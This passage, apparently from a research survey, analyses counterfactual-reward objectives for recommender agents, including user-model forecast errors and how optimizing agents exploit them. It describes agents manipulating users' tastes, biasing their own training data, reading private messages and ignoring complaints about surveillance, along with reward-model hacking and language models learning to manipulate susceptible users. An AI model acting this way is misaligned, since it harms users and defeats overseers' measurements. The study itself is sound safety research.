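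$$P(M=m \mid A=a, C=c) > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad P(M=m \mid A=a^*, C=c) > 0.$$

Among people of the same kind, every value the delicate state can take under the baseline must sometimes occur after the actual action. Otherwise the calculation requires the average outcome of a group with no members. In the game, every player keeps the original ranking after losing to the longsword, but none keeps it after losing to the mace.

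The condition also fails in the harmless version, since nobody who loses to the flashy sword keeps the original ranking. That version works only because the match in Armstrong and Gorman's diagram affects purchases through skill and ranking alone. Players who faced the longsword have the right skill and ranking, so their purchases can supply the missing data. If the model also took the opponent's weapon as an input, it could attribute the higher price to the weapon, and the ambiguity would return.

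Chatton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation. In a random violation, people with the combination exist but the sample happens to contain none, and extrapolation may help. In a structural violation, nobody could have the combination, so no statistical procedure can repair the estimate and the analyst has to change the question. The analyst can tell which kind is present only from knowledge of the subject.

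They also found that violations can depend on the direction of the comparison. Using data on 6,224 students, they asked whether religious involvement carries part of the effect of childhood violence on later dating violence. Pairing students exposed to violence with the religious involvement of the unexposed produced violations in ten subgroups, while the reverse pairing produced none. They suggest using the direction with fewer violations. The designer of a path-specific objective cannot do this, because the reverse pairing would make the agent's score depend on the ranking its own action produced.

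Methods for handling missing overlap generally still need some overlap. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) extends estimates to people without overlap, but assumes that at least part of the population has it. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) instead calculate a range whose width is proportional to the share of people who lack overlap. By the same reasoning, if 5% of players belonged to groups that always overrate the mace and prices ran from 0 to 20, the range for the average would be 1 wide. In the mace example the share is 100%, so the range is the full 0 to 20.

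### Offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a fixed dataset without letting it act, has a similar difficulty. Standard methods look for the action with the highest predicted value. *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces with Structured Policy Initialization* (2026) explains that predictions for actions absent from the data are extrapolations without evidence, and that picking the highest of them leads to overestimates. An agent that can act may correct such an error by trying the action. But acting doesn't help in the game, because every mace match the agent arranged would produce a player with an inflated ranking.

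One remedy is pessimism, which *A Tutorial* (2025) describes as lowering the predicted value of actions that the dataset covers poorly. In the third row of the table, pessimism would count against the mace match and favour the longsword. This happens because the objective evaluates each action on people whose ranking it has not changed, and only actions that leave the ranking alone produce such people. Pessimism would therefore penalise any change to the delicate state, including one that corrected a player's mistaken ranking.

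### The few players who match

In real data, a few players may keep their original ranking after losing to the mace. Armstrong and Gorman's second worry is that these players may be unrepresentative, such as an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. If such artists are the only players in the third row, the agent learns from them that the missing price is 20 and uses that price when choosing everyone's opponents.

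Suppose one player in 10,000 is such an artist. A million mace matches then include 100 artists, and ten million include 1,000. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what artists pay, but no more information about other players. Recording who is an artist doesn't solve the problem either, because positivity must hold within each group, and no non-artist keeps the original ranking.

A check for rare combinations could at least give a warning. Chatton and colleagues flag any combination whose share of a group of $n$ people falls below $5/(\sqrt{n}\,\ln n)$. For a million matches the threshold is about 0.036%, or 360 players, so the check would flag the 100 artists.

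The error could also have the opposite effect. If the exceptions were bored players who bought nothing, the agent would avoid mace opponents. Armstrong and Gorman therefore expect an agent in this position either to keep manipulating or to become unpredictable.

### Replies to the argument

Tom Everitt, a co-author of the original proposal, agreed in a comment under the post that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even without a control incentive on it, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The team had added "instrumental" to the term "control incentive" to mark this distinction. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

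Everitt's point is true by definition, because even with the skill model, changing the player's real ranking would not change the agent's score. If the game offered a mace opponent who taught the skill without inflating the ranking, the agent would value that match just as highly. But Armstrong is right about the agent's behaviour. With only the two original opponents to choose from, the agent does what a manipulative one would do.

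Farquhar and colleagues relate the argument to their stability requirement, but this covers only part of the problem. A side effect can persist even when all the agent's predictions are correct, but if the ranking model is true, a correct prediction of 5 would remove the agent's reason to prefer the mace. Their recommender simulation could not have revealed this kind of error, because the simulated user's preference for an article is the probability of clicking on it. The program can therefore calculate the clicks for any preferences without having observed them.

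In further comments, the researcher Koen Holtman gave an example where the proposal works. An agent plans five posts to suggest, and the user leaves the site the first time they don't click. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post 40% of the time, but reading it makes them certain to click on any later ones. Five panda posts therefore earn 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. An agent that ignores the change in opinion expects only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows cats. It can make this prediction from the data because every user sees the first panda post with their original opinions, although it must also assume that the same 40% applies to later posts.

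For the game, Holtman suggested extending the counterfactual to skill, so that the agent scores each match using a player with the original ranking and skill. Skill could then no longer act as a proxy for ranking. But if the match affected purchases only through these two variables, both opponents would score the same and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. Holtman thought the match could clearly affect purchases in other ways. For example, an opponent might steal possessions that the player then has to replace, and the extended objective would still reward the agent for choosing that opponent.

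The designer could also hold that route fixed. But Holtman pointed out that each addition makes the agent less able to increase purchases, and that choosing opponents with a random number generator would be a simpler way to achieve the same thing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes the limiting case, in which deleting an agent's utility altogether reliably makes it indifferent to a variable but also disconnects its behaviour from the reward function.

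### Varying skill and ranking separately

The operator could fill the third row by teaching mace skill without inflating the ranking, perhaps through a tutorial in which nobody loses. If randomly chosen players took the tutorial and then paid 5, the ranking model would be right and the incentive would disappear. If they paid 20, the skill model would be right and the objective would still favour the mace opponent, because the designer treated skill as a legitimate influence. A designer who disliked that result would have to declare skill delicate too.

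This test requires that one of the two variables can change without the other. If learning to use a mace always makes players overrate maces, no tutorial will produce a player who has the skill without overrating maces. Skill from a tutorial must also affect purchases in the same way as skill from a defeat.

Carey and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if variables act as "proxies" for one another, and suggested training the click model on data in which each user sees only one post. This works for clicks because the user decides whether to click before reading the post. Holtman agreed that it would work but noted that it severely limits the training data. The same method would not help in the game, where a single match changes both skill and ranking before the player buys anything.

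A defeat may also change much more than skill and ranking. Suppose the mace match changes ten two-valued features of the player at once, including pride, boredom and the memory of the opponent's costume. Only two of the 1,024 possible combinations occur in the two kinds of match. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026) describes a similar "combinatorial coverage gap" in training several agents together, where the data may represent each agent's actions well but lack most joint actions. Its remedy keeps some agents' actions as recorded and replaces only the others. The equivalent for the game would be to change one feature at a time. If the features' effects add up, eleven groups of players would be enough, one unchanged and one for each feature. If the effects interact, those groups would not show what happens when several features change together.

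Even complete data on every combination would not show how much weight to give each one. The designer still needs a cross-world assumption, of the kind Breum and colleagues discuss, about which skill and which baseline ranking belong to the same player. The exception is when the baseline is the ranking a player held before the match, which the operator can record.

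## How accurate a learned user model was when the truth was known

With artificial users, a programmer can compare a forecast of the counterfactual human with the truth. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a learned user model this way in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The result is early and comes from a small model and simple users, but it shows how large the forecast errors were and which policies those errors favoured.

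### The artificial users

Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, which the program divides into 36 bins of 10 degrees. Items of content also have directions. The engagement a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite. A feed $s$ is a mixture of content types, and a user with preference $u$ picks item $x$ with probability

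$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u},$$

where $s(x)$ is the item's share of the feed. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently people pick what they like. At zero they pick at random from the feed, and at very high values they almost always pick the best match. In this experiment $\beta$ depends on the user's current preference, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Users near 270 degrees are the most predictable and yield the most engagement, which gives a recommender a reason to move people there.

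All users start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. Their preferences then change by a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences. After seeing a feed, users expect later feeds to consist mostly of whatever was most common in it. They then tend towards a new preference $u'$ with a high value of

$$V(u') = E[\,0.9\; x \cdot u + 0.1\; x \cdot u'\,],$$

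where $x$ is an item from the feed they expect. In effect, they drift towards liking what they think they will get. A random recommender, which always shows an even mix of content, lets most users drift towards 80 degrees. A recommender that maximises long-run engagement drives them to 270 degrees, almost the opposite side of the circle.

### The user model

The user model learned from 10,000 logged trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and the rest for validation. The logs contained feeds and choices but no preferences. The model was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with two layers. From the history so far, it produces a probability distribution over the user's next preference, and the assumed choice rule turns this into a prediction of the next choice:

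$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}).$$

Training adjusts the model until the choices users made become likely, so the inferred preferences are those that best explain the choices, given the rule. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preference distributions can predict identical choices, but found that restricting the model to mixtures of four bell-shaped curves avoided the problem in practice.

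On the validation logs, the model predicted preferences about as well as a program that knew the true dynamics and used exact inference. No method could do better than that program with the same observations, so any large error elsewhere must come from applying the model to something other than the logs.

### Forecasting users under a random recommender

Carroll and colleagues used the random recommender to approximate having no recommender. To forecast a population under it, their program starts with an empty history. It shows a feed, uses the model to predict the user's preference and choice, samples a choice from that prediction, adds the feed and choice to the history, and repeats. The average of 1,000 of these runs closely resembled the average of 1,000 artificial users who had actually received random feeds.

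The training data came close to including the baseline policy, although Carroll and colleagues present this as a forecast for a policy absent from the data. In half of the 10,000 trajectories, the logging policy picked at random among feeds that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed the even mix 80% of the time and a concentrated feed otherwise. If it chose afresh at each step, about 11% of the trajectories in that half ($0.8^{10}$), or roughly 540, contained only the even mix and were therefore complete examples of the baseline. Carroll and colleagues chose this combination of logging policies to represent an operator whose past policies resembled the safe one.

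Scoring a recommender requires predicting what a particular user's preferences would have been, which is harder. One network estimates the user's initial preference from their choices under the actual recommender, and another predicts how that preference would have developed under random feeds. In a direct test, this forecast was somewhat less accurate than the others. Carroll and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the use of an estimated initial preference and to the change of policy. The method also discards other parts of the user's internal state, such as which feeds they expect.

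Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, describe a bias that may have contributed. It affects simulators trained on past conversations that were each labelled with a trait or outcome inferred from the whole conversation. In their example, customers buy one item 80% of the time when an agent recommends it, and another item 20% of the time. The logged agent recommended each item equally often, so half of its customers bought something. Suppose a simulator draws "buys" or "leaves" at that logged rate and then acts out the label. If a new agent always recommends the first item, the simulator still buys half the time, while real customers would buy 80% of the time.

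The second of Carroll and colleagues' networks learned in a similar way. It was trained to reproduce a trajectory from inputs that included an estimate of the initial preference based on that whole trajectory. A recommender cannot affect a user's true initial preference, but the feeds it shows later can affect this estimate.

### True and estimated scores

Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by the user's total engagement with the items they picked, judged by three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have had under the random recommender. The unpenalised policies maximise only the score based on current preferences, while the penalised policies maximise the equally weighted sum of all three.

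The random-baseline score resembles a path-specific objective, but the real user, with altered preferences, still picks the items. An agent could raise the score by changing users so that they pick what their baseline selves would like. So the penalty discourages large shifts in users' preferences but doesn't remove the agent's incentive to control them.

The table gives each true score followed by the learned model's estimate. Each policy learned by interacting with either the true artificial users or the user model. Every figure is an average over 1,000 trajectories, with a standard error below 0.1.

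| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-baseline preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained in simulation | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
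| Penalised, trained in simulation | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

The model overrated the two unpenalised policies, which moved users most, by 2.58 and 3.81, and slightly underrated both penalised ones. The 2.58 error would have been larger, but the model underrated that policy's engagement under current preferences by 1.91, which offset part of its errors on the other two scores.

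Most of the overestimate came from the random-baseline score. For the unpenalised policy trained on true users, the estimated score was 2.05, but the true score was −1.09, meaning that users picked items their baseline selves would on balance have disliked. Vagueness alone cannot explain this error, because a forecast that spread the user's preference evenly around the circle would have scored 0, which is closer to the truth.

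A likely cause is that the logs contained many baseline trajectories but hardly any in which the recommender kept pushing one way. Under the logging rule, ten consecutive feeds centred within 30 degrees of 270 would occur less than once in ten million trajectories. To simulate a user's baseline preferences, the model had to work backwards from choices made under the policy it was scoring, and the unpenalised policy probably produced histories unlike any in the logs. Carroll and colleagues did not test this explanation.

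Despite these errors, the estimates ranked both penalised policies far above both unpenalised ones. For the policies trained on true users, the real gap was 9.72 and the estimated gap was 5.96. However, the model ranked the two penalised policies in the wrong order. The one trained on true users was better by 0.53, but the model estimated it to be 0.28 worse. The result supports using such a model to separate very different policies, but gives less reason to trust it with similar ones. The model would also mislead an operator who used a fixed standard, such as accepting any policy with a positive random-baseline score, because all four policies would have been approved.

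A policy that had learned to exploit errors in the user model should score higher in the model than with true users. The penalised policy trained in simulation scored lower, with an estimated sum of 15.15 and a true sum of 15.52. The unpenalised policy trained in simulation had the most inflated sum, but it was maximising engagement, not that sum, and the model overestimated its engagement by only 0.09. These figures are evidence of forecast error rather than exploitation, although the agent could choose among only six feeds and so had little opportunity to find the model's errors.

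The setting also favoured the model. Preferences varied along a single dimension, all users began in one part of the circle, and Carroll and colleagues designed the logging policy themselves. They expect real preferences to depend on more factors, such as beliefs about the world, and expect modelling them to require larger and more varied data. They also built the environment to reward manipulation, which real services may not do.

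### When the choice rule is wrong

The scores above also relied on a correct choice rule. Suppose a user picks chess over football 73% of the time when a feed contains equal amounts of both. Under the experiment's rule, the logarithm of the odds, here 1, equals $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in how much the user likes the two subjects. That difference is 1 if $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.25 if $\beta$ is 4.

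Carroll and colleagues retrained their model with wrong values of $\beta$ around the circle. Its predictions of preferences on the validation logs stayed close to those of exact inference, but worsened when the values were further off. Forecasts worsened more than estimates of initial preferences did. Predictions of choices also worsened, and since an operator can observe choices, they suggest using the accuracy of these predictions to find a better rule.

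That signal would be weaker with real people. In the experiment every preference has the same strength, so the model cannot attribute unusually consistent choices to stronger preferences. Real preferences differ in strength, and a $\beta$ of 1 with a difference of 1 predicts the same choices as a $\beta$ of 4 with a difference of 0.25. If a feed made users more predictable without making them care more, a model with a fixed $\beta$ would wrongly infer stronger preferences.

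Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how far a small error in the assumed rule for human behaviour can distort the inferred preferences. In problems with continuous actions, for any dataset and any assumed rule, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the rule but whose inferred preferences have a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The construction changes behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, so it is unlikely to arise by accident.

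Their positive result limits the average error. If $\theta^*$ is the preference one would infer with the true rule $\pi^*$, and $\tilde\theta$ the one inferred with the assumed rule $\tilde\pi$, then

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between the two rules' predictions. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a preference parameter increases, an option that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Preferences expressed as angles on a circle break this condition, because an item that loses appeal as the angle turns regains it further round. The guarantee therefore does not carry over directly to Carroll and colleagues' users.

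In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality impaired inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did when the model knew about them. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without considering a distant one. A model that assumes foresight concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting $\beta$ to biased behaviour helped but could not always capture systematic biases.

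Mistakes about which options were available are another source of error. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the extreme case, these mistakes can push the inferred preference towards the opposite of the true one. A recommender's logs record which items the service offered, but not which ones the user noticed.

### Later tests with known preferences

More recent experiments with artificial users mostly test whether a system detects changes in preferences that it did not cause. *PEARL* (2026) reverses the five-dimensional preferences of ten users and measures how well recommendations recover. *CAPTURE* (2026) uses 480 artificial users whose preferences change abruptly, gradually or back and forth. The true preferences are known in both experiments, but recovering after a change is easier than forecasting a baseline because the system can learn from the user's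 new choices.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer a new preference before anyone states it. Its simulated users talk to an assistant for six months, during which life events change their preferences. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion but wants direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. Given the full history, a model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. The best of 25 language models chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 chose the reply that matched the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

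Finding the relevant conversations was not the main difficulty. When Li and colleagues gave two newer models only those conversations for 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence that stated how the user had changed raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Li and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history. Still, a user model that tends to miss such changes would leave the counterfactual human too close to their old self whenever the baseline would have changed them.

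Simulated people's choices can also change when they should not. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment that gave language-model users fixed tastes, showed them the same items, and raised only their activity level. The more active users kept watching as the recommendations got worse, even when items were outside their tastes. If an outrage feed made people more active, such a simulator could show a change of taste when people were only browsing more.

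Synthetic users may also change at an unrealistic pace. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measured how much users' interests changed from one day to the next, where 0 means identical interests and 1 means no overlap. Real users averaged 0.63 and synthetic users 0.17. The synthetic users' interests stayed fixed for longer and then shifted abruptly. A user model can therefore forecast synthetic users well without being tested on the day-to-day variation in real people's interests.

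## How an agent can exploit errors in the simulated human

An agent that searches for the highest score can turn a small error in the simulation into a large one. It may choose an action whose reward the simulator overrates, alter the data or observations the simulator depends on, or press the real user for information about the counterfactual user. None of this requires a plan to deceive anybody, since even a program that picks the largest number from a list can exploit an error in one of the numbers.

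### Choosing the action the simulator overrates

Suppose a recommender can choose among 100 feeds, each of which would earn 40 clicks from the counterfactual user. The simulator's estimate for each feed has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 4$ clicks. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the highest one, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about $2.5\sigma$, or 10 clicks. The chosen feed therefore has an estimate of about 50 clicks and a true value of 40.

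A longer list increases the overestimate slowly, to about $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000 feeds and $3.9\sigma$ for 10,000. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general limit. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the best-scoring of $K$ candidates is overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v \log K},$$

apart from any error that is the same for every candidate. For 100 feeds this gives $3.0\sigma$. The limit also covers an agent that adapts later candidates to earlier scores, as reinforcement learning does, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved given everything the agent has already seen. An agent that has found a weakness in the simulator and returns to it breaks that condition.

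The overestimate does no harm if all the feeds are equally good. But if one feed is better than the other 99 by $2\sigma$, the agent picks it only about a third of the time and otherwise picks a feed that is $2\sigma$ worse.

When some estimates have larger errors than others, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one with large errors. Suppose 50 feeds leave users' tastes alone, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1 click. Another 50 change users' tastes, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3 clicks because the data contain few people who read such a feed and kept their baseline tastes. If all 100 feeds are equally good, a taste-changing feed has the highest estimate more than 99.9% of the time. The agent then changes users' tastes even though its objective doesn't reward it for doing so.

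An error about who the counterfactual person is differs from an independent error because it affects the scores of all actions at once. Suppose the baseline would have left one of Carroll and colleagues' artificial users with tastes at 90 degrees on the circle, but the forecast puts them at 130. The agent chooses content at 130 degrees, which the simulator scores at 1 and the true baseline user would score at 0.77. The loss of 0.23 is the same whether the agent has 36 kinds of content or 36,000, because a wider search only finds a closer match to the wrong tastes. Testing the chosen feed again with fresh estimates would expose an independent error that happened to favor it, but not this one, because the same user model would make the same wrong forecast.

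Carroll and colleagues' experiment had only six feeds. The largest of six independent errors averages about $1.3\sigma$, which may help explain why their simulator did not overrate the penalised policy trained inside it.

### Changing what the simulator learns from

Farquhar and colleagues require that the simulated value of the delicate state not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because otherwise the control incentive returns. Retraining a user model on people the agent has influenced breaks this rule. In the two-feed example from the start, the varied feed earns 40 clicks a week from users with broad tastes, while the outrage feed earns 30 from them and 60 from users with narrow tastes. Suppose the agent's scores are added up over two weeks, and the operator retrains the user model in between, treating last week's users as if nobody had influenced them. The model initially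 forecasts broad tastes, so two weeks of the varied feed score 80. Two weeks of the outrage feed score 30 and then 60, because the first week narrows everyone's tastes and the retrained model treats those tastes as the baseline. The agent therefore has a reason to narrow tastes, since doing so earns 90 instead of 80.

The outrage feed can score higher even if retraining only partly misleads the model. Over two weeks, it does so if the retrained model assigns a probability above two thirds to narrow baseline tastes. Over twelve weeks, with one retraining after the first week, that probability only needs to be slightly above 36%.

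*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes the same danger for a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant could earn higher ratings by making the user dependent on addictive games, so that the user's preferences become easier to satisfy. The paper's test environment stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. Pushing one block corrupts the reading until new feedback arrives, while pushing the other, the reference block, corrupts every later reading as well. Retraining on influenced users is closer to pushing the reference block, because the change affects all later forecasts.

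Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent should optimise the predicted output of its current learning process, ignoring how that process may later change. In the example, the agent would score both weeks with the first week's model, giving 60 for the outrage feed and 80 for the varied one. This removes the reason to contaminate the model. It does not correct a model that has already mistaken altered tastes for baseline ones, whatever altered them. (Some baselines restart from the user's present tastes on purpose, which is a choice of baseline and not a fault in the model.)

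Partial separation may weaken the incentive without removing it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed moving each recommender to a different population of users at every step, so that it would not meet the people it had just changed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each recommender eventually returns to the same populations. When they tried the method with 20 simulated populations, preferences drifted more slowly at first but eventually further, because the swapping also made the recommendations more accurate.

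Counterfactual reward has to use observations of the real user, which the agent's actions affect. This does not in itself break the rule, because the observations serve only as evidence about a fixed fact. Armstrong and colleagues show that in a sound learning process, the agent's expected estimate after any action equals its current estimate, so the agent can learn from its actions but cannot choose them to shift the estimate in a direction it prefers.

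A fault in the inference removes that protection. Suppose one user in ten would have narrow tastes under the baseline, and that all of these users and half of the others click heavily on the outrage feed. A correct model infers from heavy clicking that the chance of narrow baseline tastes is 0.1/0.55, or about 18%, and from light clicking that it is zero. The average over all users is still 10%. A model that ignores the feed's effect on clicking classifies every heavy clicker as having narrow baseline tastes, so showing the outrage feed raises its average estimate to 55%. The agent can then increase its later scores by showing the outrage feed first. A similar fault may explain why Carroll and colleagues' model overrated the policies that moved users most, though nobody has tested this.

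Armstrong and colleagues tested what agents do when they can steer their own learning. In a grid version of their banker-or-doctor example, a robot can fetch money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have heard if it had followed a baseline of walking to the mother.

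In one version, both agents know that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9. The ordinary agent visits her first, even though it already knows her answer, and earns 9.5. In another version, both parents will say "doctor". The ordinary agent avoids them and takes the money, because until a parent answers, it can count half the banker's reward. It gives itself a score of 4.9, but its true score is −0.1. The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope and earns 0.9. These experiments are directly relevant to counterfactual reward, but the agents did not have to learn a model of a person, since a simple rule supplied the baseline answer.

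### Seeking information about the counterfactual human

If the simulation is sound, a counterfactual-reward agent can still use the real user's feedback to improve its estimate of what the user would have wanted. Everitt and colleagues' fifth claim is that the agent has no other use for this feedback. The claim follows from their diagram, in which every path from a real update of the reward function to the agent's score runs through the agent's later actions, so the update can help only by informing those actions.

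Besides assuming that the real reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world, the claim assumes that the real reward function carries no information about how the world will respond to the agent, and that the score depends on the state of the world and not on the real reward function itself. If the real reward function did carry such information, the agent might provoke the user to change it in order to learn something useful about the world from the user's reaction.

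Suppose the agent believes there is a 30% chance that a user would have had narrow tastes under the baseline. The outrage feed is then the better choice, with an expected score of 39. If the agent knew which tastes each user would have had, it could show the varied feed to those with broad tastes and the outrage feed to the rest, for an average of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46. Learning this could therefore raise its score by up to 7 clicks a week per user.

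This is often what a designer wants. In a third version of the grid, the parents answer independently and the robot does not know either answer in advance. The father lives nearer, so the ordinary agent asks him. The counterfactual agent goes to the mother, because her answer is the one the baseline would have produced. The round trip takes five turns instead of three, and the agent earns 5.0 on average. The ordinary agent expects 5.2, but by the mother's standard it earns only 2.45. When Armstrong and colleagues made the parents always agree, the counterfactual agent also went to the father, since his answer was just as informative.

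The problem in Everitt and colleagues' interrogation example arises because the objective gives an answer the same value however the agent obtained it. In the feed example, suppose that asking an optional question loses no clicks and that a random half of users answer, for an average gain of 3.5 clicks a week. Reading users' private messages reveals everyone's baseline tastes but drives away 2 clicks' worth of activity. The net gain is still 5 clicks, so an agent that counts only clicks reads the messages.

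A user's objection may not stop a counterfactual-reward agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can ignore a real update to its reward function if the user would not have made that update under the safe policy. For example, it can ignore a complaint about surveillance if there would have been no surveillance under the safe policy. The agent would avoid surveillance only if the counterfactual reward function already gave it a low score, and a user who was never surveilled may not have given any feedback about it.

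### Experiments with simulated users and learned rewards

Larger experiments have used learned reward models and simulated users to train or select language models. They are only analogies for the counterfactual case, because their simulated users respond to the agent being tested, whereas a counterfactual user is supposed to have responded to the baseline. An agent therefore cannot lead a correctly isolated counterfactual user into saying something favourable. It can still benefit from errors in the predicted reward for its actions, and the experiments show how such errors grow when an agent searches for them.

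The pattern is well established for reward models, which predict how people would rate a response. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that as the set of candidate responses grows, the quality of the highest-scoring one first rises and then falls. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. The models were rewarded based on feedback from users they had already influenced, so the experiment illustrates the incentive that counterfactual objectives are meant to remove.

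In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a reward model picked one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model had 512 answers to choose from. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar decline in agents trained to help simulated customers. Two agents trained with the same language model playing the customer, but its replies were nearly deterministic for one agent and more random for the other. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training. When a different language model played the customer, that agent's performance on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, while its results with the original customer stayed high. *LOGIGEN* concludes that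 the agent had learned phrasings that drew helpful replies from one simulator. The results would also fit an agent that had met too little variety in training, but in either case the training score no longer measured general skill.

Unlike these two experiments, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent on real people. The training runs differed only in the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Automated judges scored the assistants' conversations from 0 to 100.

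| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with simulator based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Based on other real messages, unused in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

In the human test, 283 people each compared two assistants over at least five turns of a writing task. They preferred the role-play-trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the other simulator 58.1% of the time. A 20-point gain with the role-playing user thus brought no detectable benefit to people. When the role-play-trained assistant was tested with an unfamiliar simulator, its score still rose by 12 points, so that test exposed only part of the problem. Some of the inflation may come from the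 automated judges rather than the simulated users.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated users can distort a test even when no agent is trained against them. A fixed customer-service agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by three leading language models, which were too cooperative. The researchers then built a simulator from human conversations and trained agents with it. These agents averaged 29.54 across nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. All nine test users were simulated, so the gain with real people has not been measured.

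Training on simulated users can transfer to real ones. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that tests with real people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a 2025 framework that trains agents on simulated users in tasks such as travel planning.

### Ensembles, pessimism and separate training

Averaging several user models reduces errors that the models do not share. Afrin and Shihab start from a standard formula for $J$ models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$:

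$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

In the example of 100 equal feeds, five models with uncorrelated errors would cut the average overestimate from $2.5\sigma$ to $1.1\sigma$. If the errors had a correlation of one half, five models would cut it only to $1.9\sigma$, and adding more models could not bring it below about $1.8\sigma$.

The models can agree and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the models cannot be detected from their scores alone, because the scores would be the same if there were no error and the true quality differed by that amount. User models trained on one service's logs are likely to share such an error, because the service has influenced everyone in those logs. Detecting it requires an outside measure of the truth. A trial of the baseline could provide one for a population, but not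 for a particular user.

Earlier work on language models usually applied pessimism, the lowering of uncertain scores, by combining an ensemble's outputs, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes. Yu and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and treat its prediction error as a sign that an answer is unusual. With $\hat r$ for the reward model's score and $\alpha$ for this error, they choose the answer with the highest

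$$\hat r - \lambda \alpha,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On the mathematics problems, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. On the varied reasoning tasks it fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model there and choosing the most typical answer worked better, at 22.1% with 512 answers. A penalty for unfamiliarity cannot fully rescue a score that is mostly wrong.

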